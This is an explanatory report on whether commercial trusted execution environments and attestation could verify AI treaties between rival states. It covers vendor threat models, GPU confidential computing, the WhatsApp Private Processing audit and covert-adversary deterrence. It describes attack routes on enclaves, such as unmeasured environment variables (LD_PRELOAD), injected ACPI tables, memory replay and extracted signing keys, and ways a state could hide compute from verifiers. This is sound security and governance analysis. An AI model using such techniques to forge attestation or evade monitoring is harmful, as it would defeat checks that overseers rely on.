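# Commercial Trusted Execution Environments and the Verification of AI Treaties Between Rival States

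## What is a trusted execution environment, and what could it prove to a treaty partner?

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a part of a processor, or a virtual machine running on it, that the hardware isolates from the machine's other software. The hardware also gives a remote party signed evidence of which code started inside. Chip makers sell the feature mainly to cloud customers, who run programs on other people's computers and do not want the owners to read their data. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes the aim as keeping data secret and code unaltered even when an attacker controls the operating system.

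AI policy researchers have proposed a second use. States that agreed to limit powerful AI systems would each want evidence that the others complied, but none would gladly hand over its best models for inspection. An enclave might supply the evidence while keeping the models secret. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, ask how the United States and China could check each other's compliance with a bilateral agreement, and Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set out what such checks would have to cover. Both works deal with agreements that governments may one day make.

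Suppose a state declares that one of its data centres, with 10,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI computing), runs only approved models. This example follows one in Gloria Z's (2026) *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, written during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The state owns the hardware and makes the claim, so it is the prover. The verifier, which checks the claim, could be the rival government or an international body.

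### From isolated memory to a signed report

On an ordinary server, several virtual machines share one processor under the control of a program called the hypervisor, which can read all their memory. An enclave removes that access. Through memory isolation, the processor blocks all outside software, including the hypervisor, from reading or writing the enclave's region of memory. Through memory encryption, the processor encrypts the enclave's data before sending it to the separate memory chips, using a key that no software on the machine can read. The hypervisor still allocates memory, disk space and devices, and it can still observe which addresses the enclave uses and when.

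The verifier needs to know what is running in the enclave, which secrecy alone does not show. The hardware therefore takes a measurement, which is a hash, or short digital fingerprint, of the code and settings it loads into the enclave. Even a small change to the code yields a different hash. When software starts in stages, the processor updates the measurement at each stage to H(old value ‖ H(next component)), where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings. Software that starts later can add to this value but cannot erase the record of what started before it.

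Attestation reports the measurement to an outside party. In the example, the two states first agree on the program that the data centre may run. The verifier's engineers read its source code and build it themselves with the same compiler and libraries as the prover, so they know which hash to expect. The verifier then checks a server as follows.

1. The verifier picks a fresh random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the server.
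2. The hardware already holds the measurement from the moment the enclave launched. It writes the measurement, the nonce and the version numbers of its own firmware into a report.
3. The hardware signs the report with an attestation key that belongs to this particular chip.
4. The verifier checks the signature and follows a chain of certificates from the attestation key up to the chip maker's root key. Without the chain, the verifier would know only that some key had signed something, so the whole check rests on the maker's care of that root key.
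5. The verifier compares the nonce with the one it sent, the firmware versions with those it still considers safe, and the measurement with the expected hash.

The nonce stops the prover from replaying a report saved when the server was running the expected software. But it shows only that the signature is recent, not when the software was measured. Software that matched the expected hash at launch may have changed since, for instance if someone exploited a flaw in the operating system's kernel and swapped out a library.

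A matching hash covers only what was measured. Gloria Z cites an audit of WhatsApp's enclave design by Trail of Bits, a security firm, which found that incomplete measurement was a major source of vulnerabilities, because environment variables and launch options can change what a program does without changing its hash. For the declared data centre, the obvious gap is the model itself. If the approved program loads whatever weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) it finds on the disk, the measurement identifies the program but not the model. The program would have to hash the weights and refuse any that are not on the approved list. Even then, two different models could share one hash if the scheme leaves the order of the numbers unspecified or checks them too early in the loading process.

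### Why treaty designers are interested

Scher and Thiergart write that enclaves could run only code that both parties have approved, without giving either access to the other's sensitive data. Both governments can read the code of the inference program (the software that turns a user's input into a model's output), but the verifier never needs to see the model's weights or the users' conversations. The prover can keep its weights encrypted and release the decryption key only to an enclave that has passed attestation, a commercial practice described in NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*.

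The verifier may also have secrets to protect. It may want to test a model for dangerous abilities without showing the prover the test questions, because a prover who knew them could train the model to pass. Baker and colleagues describe an arrangement in which both sides send encrypted material to a program they have examined in advance, and the program releases little more than "pass" or "fail". This protects the prover because the verifier cannot smuggle much information out through such a limited output. The UK AI Security Institute has already piloted confidential evaluations along these lines with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software.

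The approved program could also keep the records that a treaty needs. Gloria Z suggests that it log each inference run and the computing resources used, and periodically add summaries to a public log that no one can rewrite undetected. An entry would record that a given model turned input X into output Y at a given time, with hashes in place of the actual data. The verifier would have reason to believe the log because attestation shows that it was written by code the verifier has read.

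Other methods could do some of this. Zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to prove a statement without revealing the data behind it, can show that a particular model produced an output. They don't require trust in the chip, but according to Gloria Z they slow inference by several orders of magnitude. Enclaves are fast, and cloud companies already run them. Their value to a treaty depends on whether the hardware can resist attacks by its owner, and NVIDIA, for one, excludes sophisticated physical attacks from the threats it claims to counter.

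### Processes, virtual machines and GPUs

Commercial enclaves differ in how much software they protect. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), an early design, protects a single application. Developers had to write software specially for SGX and fit it into a small amount of memory, which made it poorly suited to AI. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP instead protect an entire virtual machine, including its operating system. This is called a confidential virtual machine. Existing programs can run in one with few changes, and Google, Microsoft and Tencent rent them out.

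The convenience enlarges the trusted computing base, meaning all the hardware, firmware and software that must behave correctly for the security claim to hold. A verifier who accepts a confidential virtual machine must trust a whole operating system as well as the inference program. Companies that sell private AI services reduce the amount of software to trust by removing remote login, the package manager and the command shell, but they have to keep the kernel because the GPU's driver needs one.

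The GPU needs separate protection because it has its own memory, which the processor's protections do not cover. NVIDIA introduced a confidential mode with its Hopper generation of chips (the H100 and H200) and extended it to the Blackwell generation. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains how the GPU connects to the confidential virtual machine. The driver inside the virtual machine and the firmware on the GPU first agree on a secret session key over the open connection between them. The GPU then attests to its identity and firmware using its own key, and programs may run on it only after that attestation succeeds. A verifier of the example data centre would want reports from both the processor and the GPU for every server.

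Data still has to cross between the two, but the GPU cannot read the enclave's private memory directly. The processor side therefore encrypts each item and places it in a "bounce buffer", an area of ordinary shared memory, from which the GPU fetches and decrypts it. An authentication tag reveals any alteration on the way, and a counter at each end makes a replayed message fail. Nertney and Mandakolathur also describe a successor, in which the link itself encrypts traffic and the GPU becomes a full member of the enclave with direct access to its memory. That requires support from the processor, the GPU and any switch between them, and Yin and Wang wrote in *The Serialized Bridge* (May 2026) that mainstream software had yet to ship it.

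### How many GPUs fit in one enclave

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) records that the first software releases of NVIDIA's feature were limited to a single GPU. NVIDIA then added a mode called Protected PCIe, which assigns all eight Hopper GPUs in a server to one confidential virtual machine but leaves the traffic between those GPUs unencrypted.

Blackwell hardware can encrypt that traffic, but software support came later. Nertney and Mandakolathur's white paper of August 2025 describes an eight-GPU mode, but NVIDIA's release notes from the same month (NVIDIA, 2025) list Blackwell support for single GPUs only. A reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* said the feature would come in a later release, and a user afterwards reported working eight-GPU systems. By June 2026, Asad and Grunseid could run models across eight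 B200 GPUs with encrypted links, as described in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* now lists multi-GPU support for both the B200 and B300 server designs.

Yin and Wang's results with the B300 were more mixed. They ran a fully working two-GPU enclave and saw healthy connections among four GPUs, but a software bug on the host blocked their eight-GPU test. They also found that attestation does not cover the Fabric Manager, a program on the host that configures the switches routing traffic between GPUs, or the routes it sets. This gap matters more for a treaty than for a cloud customer because, in the example, the host belongs to the prover.

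Sources disagree about how the GPU's own memory is protected. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100 leaves its memory unprotected and that Blackwell encrypts it. Yin and Wang write that access controls guard the memory without encryption, citing their measurements of almost no slowdown for work that stays on the GPU. Those measurements fit their account but do not prove it, since fast encryption hardware could produce a similar result. Encryption would make little difference against someone who has only software access to the machine, but it may matter against someone who can open the chip's package.

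NVIDIA advertises its Rubin generation as the first trusted execution environment to span a whole rack, which holds 72 GPUs, and NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists Rubin among the supported platforms. On 21 October 2026, however, Super Protocol (2026), a vendor of confidential computing services, still listed the Rubin rack as "expected". It also reported that NVIDIA had that day announced a variant for existing Blackwell racks, which requires customers to build and secure the host's operating system themselves. Published measurements so far cover enclaves of at most eight GPUs, so the 10,000 GPUs in the example would form at least 1,250 enclaves, each with attestations to check.

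The slowdown looks bearable, at least for inference. Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of about 1 to 3 per cent with well-tuned software, against 30 to 40 per cent for some untuned set-ups, and a loss of 10 to 13 per cent for training on eight GPUs. Yin and Wang found losses of 13 to 27 per cent when serving models on a B300, and traced most of them to encrypted data transfer between the processor and the GPU. Changing one scheduling setting recovered more than half of the loss in their main test. Both teams work for companies in the industry, and Asad and Grunseid assumed the enclave was secure.

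### The four things a verifier would need to know

Baker and colleagues confine their scheme to large-scale AI, which they define as using thousands of advanced chips over several months. They divide verification into four subgoals. The verifier must establish that the prover did the computing it declared, that this computing meets the agreed rules, that known data centres do no large-scale computing beyond what the prover declared, and that no hidden data centres exist. If all four hold, no large-scale violation is possible. A prover that wants to cheat will do so where it is least likely to be caught, so the chance of detecting a violation is roughly the chance that the weakest check would catch it.

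Enclaves most directly help the verifier check whether the declaration is accurate. When a server in the example attests that it is running the agreed program, and that program logs the hash of each model it loads, the verifier has evidence that the declared models did the declared work. This is evidence of integrity, meaning that a computation or report is what it is claimed to be, and it is only as reliable as the hardware's attestations.

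If the treaty lists approved models by hash, a treaty partner can check whether the declared work meets the rules by comparing the log with the list. If approval depends on what a model can do, someone has to test the model, and an enclave can run those tests without exposing the weights. The enclave can't ensure that the tests are good, and Baker and colleagues treat writing sound technical rules and evaluations as a separate, unsolved problem.

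Enclaves help much less with showing that a known data centre does nothing else, a property called completeness. An attestation covers only one enclave. The same hypervisor could start a second virtual machine running a forbidden model, and the first enclave could not detect it. According to NVIDIA's support page, its confidential-container software requires all GPUs on a server to belong to one virtual machine, which would leave none for a second. But Yin and Wang ran two separate enclaves side by side on a single B300 server, so the hardware allows a split. Gloria Z calculates how few GPUs a cheat would need. If each GPU performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, 1 per cent of the 10,000 performs 10¹⁷ per second. This hidden share would reach 10²⁴ operations, the "strict threshold" in MIRI's proposed treaty, in 10⁷ seconds, or a little under four months.

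To close that gap, the verifier would have to account for every chip at all times. It could require each GPU to attest frequently, compare the declared work with the data centre's power draw and network traffic, and rerun randomly chosen declared jobs. Baker and colleagues consider a more ambitious version, in which every AI chip starts only with approved system software that records what the chip does. The prover could then use the chip only with the enclave on, rather than switching it on for particular jobs.

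Attestation cannot detect hidden data centres, because a chip unknown to the verifier receives no nonce and sends no report. To address this, Scher and Thiergart would track the chips, starting at the fabrication plants or with a declared stock that inspectors count, and would use cameras to make sure that none leave. They also discuss chips that prove their location by how fast they answer signals from servers around the world. That method, like attestation, fails if the prover can extract the chip's private key.

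## Whom do commercial enclaves defend against, and whom do they leave out?

Before designing an enclave, a chip maker defines a threat model, a statement of which attackers the enclave should withstand and what they can do. An attack outside the threat model may well succeed, and the maker does not promise a fix. These exclusions matter a great deal to a treaty partner because the prover in the example owns the building, the servers and the cables between them.

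### What the makers cover and exclude

AMD sells its confidential virtual machines as protection against the software that runs the server. As Singh explains in *SEV-SNP Overview*, a set of AMD slides, the first version encrypted a virtual machine's memory, the second also encrypted the contents of the processor's registers, and SEV-SNP added protection against tampering. SEV-SNP should stop a malicious hypervisor from overwriting the virtual machine's memory, replacing it with an old copy or moving it to a different address.

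A white paper by AMD (2020) sets out the threat model in a table. The model covers an attacker who removes the memory modules and analyses them later, since their contents are encrypted. It does not cover an attacker who alters the memory while the virtual machine is running, a hypervisor that refuses to run the virtual machine, or several side channels, which are leaks through indirect signs such as timing or patterns of memory use. A copy of the table on Rust Digger, a catalogue of software packages, shows no protection against an attacker who probes the processor's cache, tracks which pages of memory a program uses or reads the performance counters. AMD also asks readers to treat each description as "a goal that AMD strived to achieve", which is weaker than a guarantee.

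Intel designed SGX and TDX to defend against similar attackers. SGX is designed to protect an application from all software outside it, including the operating system. TDX is designed to protect virtual machines from the hypervisor and the cloud company's administrators, but it relies on a small Intel-signed software module to manage those machines. Intel has patched many side channels in its processors, but it leaves SGX developers responsible for writing programs that don't reveal secrets through their timing or memory use.

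Reshetova and Bilbao, in *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, explain how these assumptions affect Linux. Its developers have traditionally worried about malicious programs and a limited set of outsiders who reach the kernel through a network or a port such as USB. In a confidential virtual machine, they must also treat the host as hostile, even though it still supplies devices, a clock and the signals between processors. Even an emergency shutdown is harder, because the virtual machine cannot trust the host to deliver the signal that stops its other processors. The developers do not try to prevent the host from crashing the virtual machine.

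NVIDIA's confidential mode defends against hostile software on the host and anyone who tries to read or alter traffic between the processor and the GPU. It also switches off performance counters that could reveal what the GPU is computing. Its threat model excludes sophisticated physical attacks and denial of service.

The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) gives the position of an industry body to which all three makers belong. Its threat model includes "basic" physical attacks, such as removing memory, monitoring a data bus or plugging a device into a port. It excludes attacks that need long or invasive access to the hardware, such as scraping a chip open and probing it under an electron microscope. Side channels are in neither list and have a separate heading.

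| Product or body | In scope | Partly in scope | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Operating system, hypervisor, administrators, other tenants, remote software | Removal of memory; side channels, which Intel leaves largely to developers; memory tampering and replay, on early versions only | Sustained physical attack; denial of service; Intel itself |
| Intel TDX | Hypervisor, administrators, other tenants, remote software | Removal of memory; corruption of memory, if the operator turns on an integrity check; some side channels | Replay of memory by a device on the bus; other sustained physical attack; denial of service; Intel itself |
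| AMD SEV-SNP | Hypervisor, administrators, other tenants, remote software | Removal of memory; some attacks on interrupts and branch prediction, through optional features | Tampering with memory in use; cache, page-level and performance-counter side channels; denial of service to the virtual machine; AMD itself |
| NVIDIA confidential mode | Hypervisor, administrators, other tenants, remote software | Taps on the link between processor and GPU; leaks through performance counters | Sophisticated physical attack; denial of service; NVIDIA itself |
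| Confidential Computing Consortium | Attacks on software, firmware, attestation protocols and cryptography | "Basic" physical attacks; simple supply-chain attacks, such as an added debugging port; side channels | Long or invasive physical attack; attacks during chip manufacture or key creation; denial of service |

None of the makers treats itself as an attacker, so a customer who distrusts the maker has no reason to believe the attestation.

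Secondhand descriptions of enclaves can claim more protection than the makers do. RAND's guide repeats a claim from Vaultody, a company that stores digital assets, that enclaves are tamper-proof against physical access. The makers' own lists contradict this, and researchers have published physical attacks on both Intel's and AMD's enclaves. AMD declined to fix one of these attacks, explaining in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* that it fell outside the threat model.

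### Why the exclusions suit the cloud market

The Consortium's stated goal is to make breaking into an enclave "not an economically or logically viable attack" for a machine's owner, operator or intruder, in a passage quoted by Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025). This goal is economic, so an attack may remain possible if it costs more than the data are worth.

By that standard, excluding physical attacks is reasonable for a cloud service. MITRE's *CRAF Annex C Threat Model* (2026), a draft for public review, contrasts cloud computing with embedded devices, whose attackers often have physical access. Cloud companies keep their servers in guarded buildings, which few people who might want a customer's data can enter. A flaw in a hypervisor could expose thousands of servers to one remote attacker, whereas someone who physically tampers with memory must first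 find the server that holds the data and can work on only one server at a time.

The company that owns the building could let its own staff in, but it has signed contracts with its customers and would lose business if they found out. Amazon, for example, promises in its service terms that its operators have no access to customers' data on its Nitro servers, and according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, an outside firm has reviewed the design. The customer relies on the hardware to stop hackers and rogue employees, and on the law and the company's reputation to restrain the company as a whole.

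Denial of service is also a different problem for a paying customer. A cloud company must be able to shut down a virtual machine for maintenance or unpaid bills. If it does so without good reason, the customer notices at once and can switch providers.

Price and speed matter too. Sensors, sealed casings and stronger memory checks would make every server more expensive, even for buyers who never switch the enclave on. As for the maker, customers already depend on its chips for everything else they run, and a maker caught planting a flaw would risk its whole business.

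These reasons are weak when the suspected cheat owns the building. The audit of WhatsApp's service also showed that breaking into one server can expose more than that server, contrary to what the argument about cost assumes.

### How enclaves gave up some memory protection

Intel weakened SGX's memory protection to meet demand for speed and capacity. Early SGX processors encrypted an enclave's memory and detected whether anyone had altered it or replaced it with an old copy, an attack called replay. Later server processors still encrypted the memory but no longer detected alteration or replay by someone with access to the memory chips.

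The early processors stored an authentication code with each 64-byte block of memory to detect alteration. The processor computed the code with a secret key, so a forged block would fail the check. An old block would pass, because its code was genuine. An attacker could record a block and its code, wait for the program to change the block, and then put both back. A program counting inference runs, for instance, might then read an old total as the current one.

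The processor therefore gave each block a counter, increased it with every write and used it to compute the block's authentication code. If an attacker put back an old block, its code would not match the current count. There were too many counters to keep on the chip, so most sat in the same exposed memory, where an attacker could replay them as well. Intel solved this by arranging the counters in a tree. Each group of counters had its own authentication code, which depended on a counter one level up, and the processor kept the top level on the chip.

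The tree needs more time and space as memory grows. The 128 megabytes that early SGX processors typically reserved contain 2²¹ blocks, or 8⁷, so if each node covers eight nodes below it, the tree needs seven levels. A terabyte contains 2³⁴ blocks and needs twelve. The processor can cache recently used counters, but a program that accesses scattered parts of a large memory must often wait while the processor fetches and checks several levels. The codes and counters also took up about a quarter of those 128 megabytes on early SGX processors, leaving programs roughly 96.

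Large AI models need hundreds of gigabytes of memory. In its 2021 server processors, Intel raised the SGX limit to as much as 512 gigabytes per processor by removing the tree of counters and the authentication codes and only encrypting the memory. TDX uses similar encryption and can add an authentication code, but it has no tree of counters, so an attacker can put back an old block of memory with its old code and the check will still pass.

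The newer designs instead rely on the processor to check which software is requesting access to memory. AMD's processors keep a table of which virtual machine owns each page of memory, and they block a hypervisor from writing to a page it does not own. This works against software attacks because software can reach memory only through the processor, but a device wired directly to the memory chips bypasses the check.

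In *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*, Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025) of Trail of Bits, the firm that audited WhatsApp's enclaves, describe a possible attack using an external memory device. An engineer connects the device to a server through CXL, a connection for external memory, and uses it to restore an old copy of the memory page that holds the seed for random numbers. The virtual machine then repeats a number that its encryption should use only once, and the engineer takes over its operating system. They did not attempt the attack, and they rated it as difficult.

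Most cloud customers benefited from the trade-off because they gained room for large programs and lost a defence against attackers they did not expect to face. A verifier has more to lose because it relies on the enclave's records being correct, and a prover who tampers with memory might be able to change those records.

### What private AI services add

Companies that use enclaves to keep AI conversations private have tried to fill some of these gaps. Gloria Z compares services from Apple, WhatsApp, Google and a smaller company, Tinfoil, and finds a common pattern. The app on the user's phone checks the enclave's attestation and opens an encrypted channel that ends inside the enclave. The company also gives outsiders some way to audit the software. A treaty verifier would perform much the same check as the app, so Gloria Z hopes that verifiers could build on systems that companies already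 have a commercial reason to improve.

Apple has paid particular attention to the hardware supply chain for Private Cloud Compute, a service announced in June 2024 that processes AI requests from Apple devices on servers with Apple's own chips. Apple takes high-resolution images of each server's components before it seals the server and activates a tamper switch, and it inspects the server again when it arrives at the data centre. Several teams compare their records while an outside observer monitors the process. Apple then issues a certificate for the server's keys, and a user's device will not send data to a server without one. These checks make it harder to slip in an altered server, but they offer less protection against Apple itself, which designs the chips, writes the software, runs the service and issues the certificates.

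WhatsApp's Private Processing service summarises messages and helps users write them, using AMD processors and NVIDIA H100 GPUs. In *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025), Meta promises that no one, including Meta, can access the messages. It brought in two other companies to support that promise. Fastly relays each request and removes the user's internet address, so that Meta should not be able to steer a particular person's messages to a server it has compromised. Cloudflare signs and logs the hash of each software release, and the app will not connect to software without this signature.

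Hess and colleagues' threat model for the service goes somewhat beyond the makers' lists. It includes Meta engineers who have lasting physical access to the servers, who put malicious code into a release or who feed an enclave the wrong time. It excludes specialised physical attacks on the chips, flaws planted by AMD or NVIDIA, theft of either company's root key, and secret cooperation between Meta and Fastly or Cloudflare. The service therefore protects users much more from Meta's staff than from Meta itself, if the company were determined to defeat the protections.

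Pattern Labs, an AI security company, and Anthropic describe a more symmetrical design, in which the model's owner, the user who supplies the data and the company that runs the servers each treat the other two as possible attackers. The enclave holds a general program that loads and runs models and contains no secrets. All three parties should be able to read and compile the program's source code, because a party that compiled it alone could add a back door.

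This comes close to what two mutually suspicious states would want, but the design still relies on the company that runs the servers to protect the hardware. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that this company must guarantee that no one has compromised the hardware's root of trust. In the treaty example, the company would be the prover. They list physical attacks and flaws planted at the manufacturer as "systemic" risks, some of which may fall outside the threat model. They advise installing patches promptly and, for the most sensitive models, employing experts to look for undiscovered flaws. They also cite a RAND report on securing model weights, which calls for enclaves that are protected against physical attack wherever a model's theft would be especially dangerous. The manufacturers' current threat models do not cover sustained physical attacks.

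### What the WhatsApp audit found

Six consultants from Trail of Bits examined WhatsApp's service in February 2025, before its launch, with access to the source code and Meta's servers. They spent a combined 12 working weeks on it. Their report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), lists 28 findings: 8 of high severity, 4 medium, 4 low and 12 informational. Of these, 11 concerned cryptography, 6 concerned exposed data, and 6 concerned inputs that the software failed to check. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) describes a separate audit, which brought the total to 49 findings, according to heise online's *Writing Help*.

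Two of the most serious findings concerned settings that the measurement did not cover. The host supplied each virtual machine with a disk image containing configuration files and certificates. One file set environment variables, named values that programs read when they start. A Meta engineer could have added a variable called LD_PRELOAD, which makes Linux load a chosen file of code into a program. The engineer could have put that code on the same disk, disguised as one of the records that prove a release is in Cloudflare's log. The malicious code would then have run with full privileges inside the enclave, and the attestation would have remained valid because the hash did not include the disk. Meta now accepts only a fixed set of variables and restricts the characters and length of their values.

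The other gap involved ACPI tables, which describe a machine's hardware to its operating system. The host supplies these tables, which can contain small programs that the operating system runs as it starts. The auditors wrote a table for a nonexistent device and used it to write a value of their choice to an address in the virtual machine's memory. A hostile host could have used the same method to run its own code after the hardware took the measurement. Meta replaced the software that starts the virtual machine, so the measurement now includes the expected hash of the tables and the virtual machine rejects tables that don't match it.

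The virtual machines that ran the language models did not check the GPUs' attestations, so the evidence from NVIDIA's hardware had no effect. The virtual machines now check the attestations of GPUs and switches before the service starts.

WhatsApp's app also checked attestations incorrectly. It accepted the security patch level that AMD's firmware reported about itself, without checking it against AMD's certificate. An attacker who had taken over old firmware could therefore have passed it off as the latest version. The app also did not send a nonce, so an attacker who broke into an enclave once and copied its keys could have used a saved attestation to impersonate it indefinitely, from any computer. Meta fixed both problems.

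By August 2025 Meta had resolved 16 of the 28 issues and partly resolved 4. It left the other 8, all of low or informational severity, unresolved and gave its reasons. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* says in its introduction that Meta patched all the vulnerabilities that compromised the service's privacy, but the full report marks two of the eight high-severity findings as only partly resolved.

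The auditors attribute the problems to how Meta built and deployed the service, not to a fundamental flaw in the idea of an enclave. The evidence mostly supports them, as Meta closed the gaps in measurement without new hardware. But Meta, a well-resourced company, missed those gaps until outsiders looked. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, has concluded that confidential computing cannot secure an entire system on its own, partly because each program needs hardening against the host. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) likewise says that the security benefits depend on how fully customers build the technology into their networks and programs.

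One of the two partly resolved findings is that outsiders could not compile Meta's source code and obtain the same hash, so they had no simple way to confirm that a release matched its source. Meta has since moved to automated builds and more open-source components, but Hess and colleagues report that the images are still not fully reproducible. They held the service to a standard of "eventual transparency", under which malicious code may run for a while if someone is likely to discover it later. The prospect of later discovery may deter a company that depends on its users' trust, but a treaty verifier would probably want to find a violation before it had done much harm.

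The other concerns the identity of the chip. WhatsApp's app originally accepted an attestation from any genuine AMD processor, wherever it was and whoever owned it. Keys extracted from some of these processors are freely available online, and AMD was still issuing certificates for them. A Meta engineer could have used one of these keys to set up a fake enclave without touching any of Meta's servers. Meta now records the identity of each processor when it joins the service and publishes a hash of its certificate. Hess and colleagues accept that this helps detect later changes, but it cannot show that a processor was sound when Meta enrolled it. They advise Meta to document who has handled each processor, fit its servers with tamper-evident seals and invite third parties to inspect them.

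## What changes when the owner of the machine is a state bound by a treaty?

The auditors of WhatsApp's service looked mainly for ways rogue engineers could defeat protections that the company wanted. In the treaty example, the owner of the data centre may want the protections to fail. It can order its best engineers to attack its own servers, and as a government it can also draw on laws, intelligence services and domestic companies.

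### What the prover and the verifier could each do

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya assumes a worst case in which the prover is a government working with all its domestic companies, the verifier is another such alliance, and both have the most advanced hacking capabilities in the world. Cankaya works at MIRI and published the paper as a draft so that specialists could correct it.

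The prover aims to break the treaty's rules without the verifier finding out. Cankaya's sample rules would let states run only AI systems on an approved list, even for internal use, and would ban uses such as fraud and covert influence campaigns. Cankaya considers running an approved model for a banned purpose the hardest violation to detect. An enclave's attestation would look normal, because both the program and the model would be the agreed ones. Someone or something would have to examine the requests sent to the model, which the prover wants to keep secret.

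Anyone with enough money can buy identical servers and practise on them. A prover can fail on a practice server as often as it likes without anyone noticing, then use only the attacks that work reliably. A thief who wants a cloud customer's data can also practise, but still has to get into a guarded building. Cankaya sees a limit to rehearsal. If several independent devices monitor the data centre, an attack has to defeat all of them at once and make them produce plausible false records, because the verifier would notice if the records stopped.

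A government can also enlist companies to help it cheat. Cloud customers rely on contracts and reputation to restrain the operator, but a government that orders an operator to cheat can keep the order secret and protect the operator from lawsuits. If the chip maker is in the same country, the government may be able to compel it too. Gloria Z thinks relying only on makers based in one country is probably unacceptable. Cankaya doubts that states would trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, let alone their own.

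The prover also has reason to distrust the verifier, since inspections give the verifier a chance to steal model weights, code and training data. The verifier's monitoring devices could hide stolen data in their legitimate messages, or leak it through radio signals or sound. Inspectors or guards could carry secrets out of the building. Cankaya suggests that the prover might insist on inspectors of varied backgrounds who watch one another.

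In the cloud, an enclave hides a customer's secrets from the owner of the machine. Under a treaty, most of the secrets belong to the owner, and the main danger is that the owner will falsify the evidence. The enclave therefore has to prevent the owner from tampering with the evidence and prevent the verifier from learning the owner's secrets. A few items, such as the verifier's test questions, still have to be hidden from the owner. So does the secret key that the chip uses to sign its attestations, because an owner that can read the key can forge the evidence.

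### The strongest class of attacker

Cankaya places these attackers in "OC5", the top class on a scale introduced in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The report divides hacking operations into five classes of "operational capacity", which mark points on a continuous range of skill and resources. For the report, RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry, AI companies and elsewhere.

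OC5 covers the top-priority operations of the world's most capable cyber institutions. Such an operation may have the equivalent of 1,000 people working for years, with expertise years ahead of public research and a budget of up to $1 billion. The state can also give them legal cover, intercept communications for them, and let them use infrastructure it has developed over decades.

Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, apply the same scale to the theft of research ideas. The experts they consulted thought that attackers of every class could easily exploit human weaknesses, such as an employee who talks too freely. To resist the two strongest classes, a company might need isolated buildings shielded against stray signals, staff vetting to government standards and limits on its researchers' travel. It might not manage all this without government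 help. Under a treaty, a prover could get that help from its own government. The help would protect the prover's models from the verifier, but it would not protect the verifier from the prover.

The scale describes an attacker's skill, staff and money. Unlike an outside thief, a treaty prover also has lawful control of the building and the machines from the start.

| | Commercial cloud | AI treaty between rivals |
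|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Hostile software, other tenants, dishonest administrators | The prover state with its companies; the verifier state with its own |
| Physical access | Little or none, because the cloud company guards the building | Full access for the prover; some access for the verifier through inspectors and devices |
| Time | Usually limited, because the attack must pay for itself and the operator may notice | Years, with unlimited rehearsal on copies |
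| Influence over the chip maker | None, by assumption | Possible legal power over a domestic maker; espionage or sabotage against a foreign one |
| What needs protection, and from whom | The customer's data and code, from the operator and other tenants | The evidence of compliance, from the prover; the prover's models and data, from the verifier |
| Cost of failure | Leaked data, lost business, lawsuits | A secret violation that gives one state an advantage, or the theft of a state's best models |

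The last row makes the treaty case harder than the other rows suggest. A state that believes a false report will keep to the agreed limits while its rival moves ahead, whereas without a treaty it would at least have known it had no assurance.

### Cheats that need to stay hidden

No enclave is likely to stop every attack by a state that owns the machine. Cankaya argues that a treaty doesn't require this, because a state that cheats normally wants to keep the cheating secret.

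The idea comes from cryptography. Aumann and Lindell (2010), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, study how parties who distrust each other can compute a joint result without revealing their private inputs. Cryptographers had usually assumed one of two kinds of opponent. A semi-honest opponent follows the agreed procedure but tries to learn more than it should, while a malicious opponent may do anything. Protection against malicious opponents was possible in theory but usually too slow for practical use. Aumann and Lindell therefore define a covert adversary, which may cheat in any way but does not want to be caught. They think this describes many business, political and diplomatic settings, where exposure brings embarrassment and a loss of reputation.

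Their definition requires a minimum chance of discovery, called the deterrence factor and written ε. If a way of cheating would succeed with probability p, the honest parties must detect it with probability at least ε × p. An adversary that takes the risk may still learn the other side's secrets or distort the result.

One of their protocols shows how random checks produce this deterrence. One party prepares ℓ encrypted copies of the program that the two will run together. The other party picks all but one of the copies at random, has them opened and checks them, and the two then run the copy that remains. A cheat who corrupts a single copy succeeds only if the other party happens to leave that copy closed, which has a probability of 1/ℓ. The protocol also splits each bit of input into m random shares to block another way of cheating, and its deterrence factor is

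ε = (1 − 1/ℓ)(1 − 2¹⁻ᵐ).

ε is one half when ℓ = m = 3 and about 0.9 when ℓ = m = 10. When ε is one half, the protocol is only a constant factor slower than one for semi-honest opponents.

Cankaya draws a condition for deterrence from this work. A state will refrain from cheating if

chance of detection × penalty > expected gain.

An openly hostile attacker can keep trying after it fails, but a single failure may expose a covert attacker. If the verifier has a 5 per cent chance of catching each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one of 60 attempts. The verifier can therefore combine several imperfect checks.

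Aumann and Lindell can prove the value of ε for their protocols, but the designers of a treaty would have to estimate the chance of detection for a whole data centre. The gain and the penalty are even harder to estimate. A government that expects a decisive military advantage from AI may put the gain above any penalty other states could impose. The penalty also depends on whether those states would act. Baker and colleagues list enforcement among the broader challenges for verification, though they think it may be manageable.

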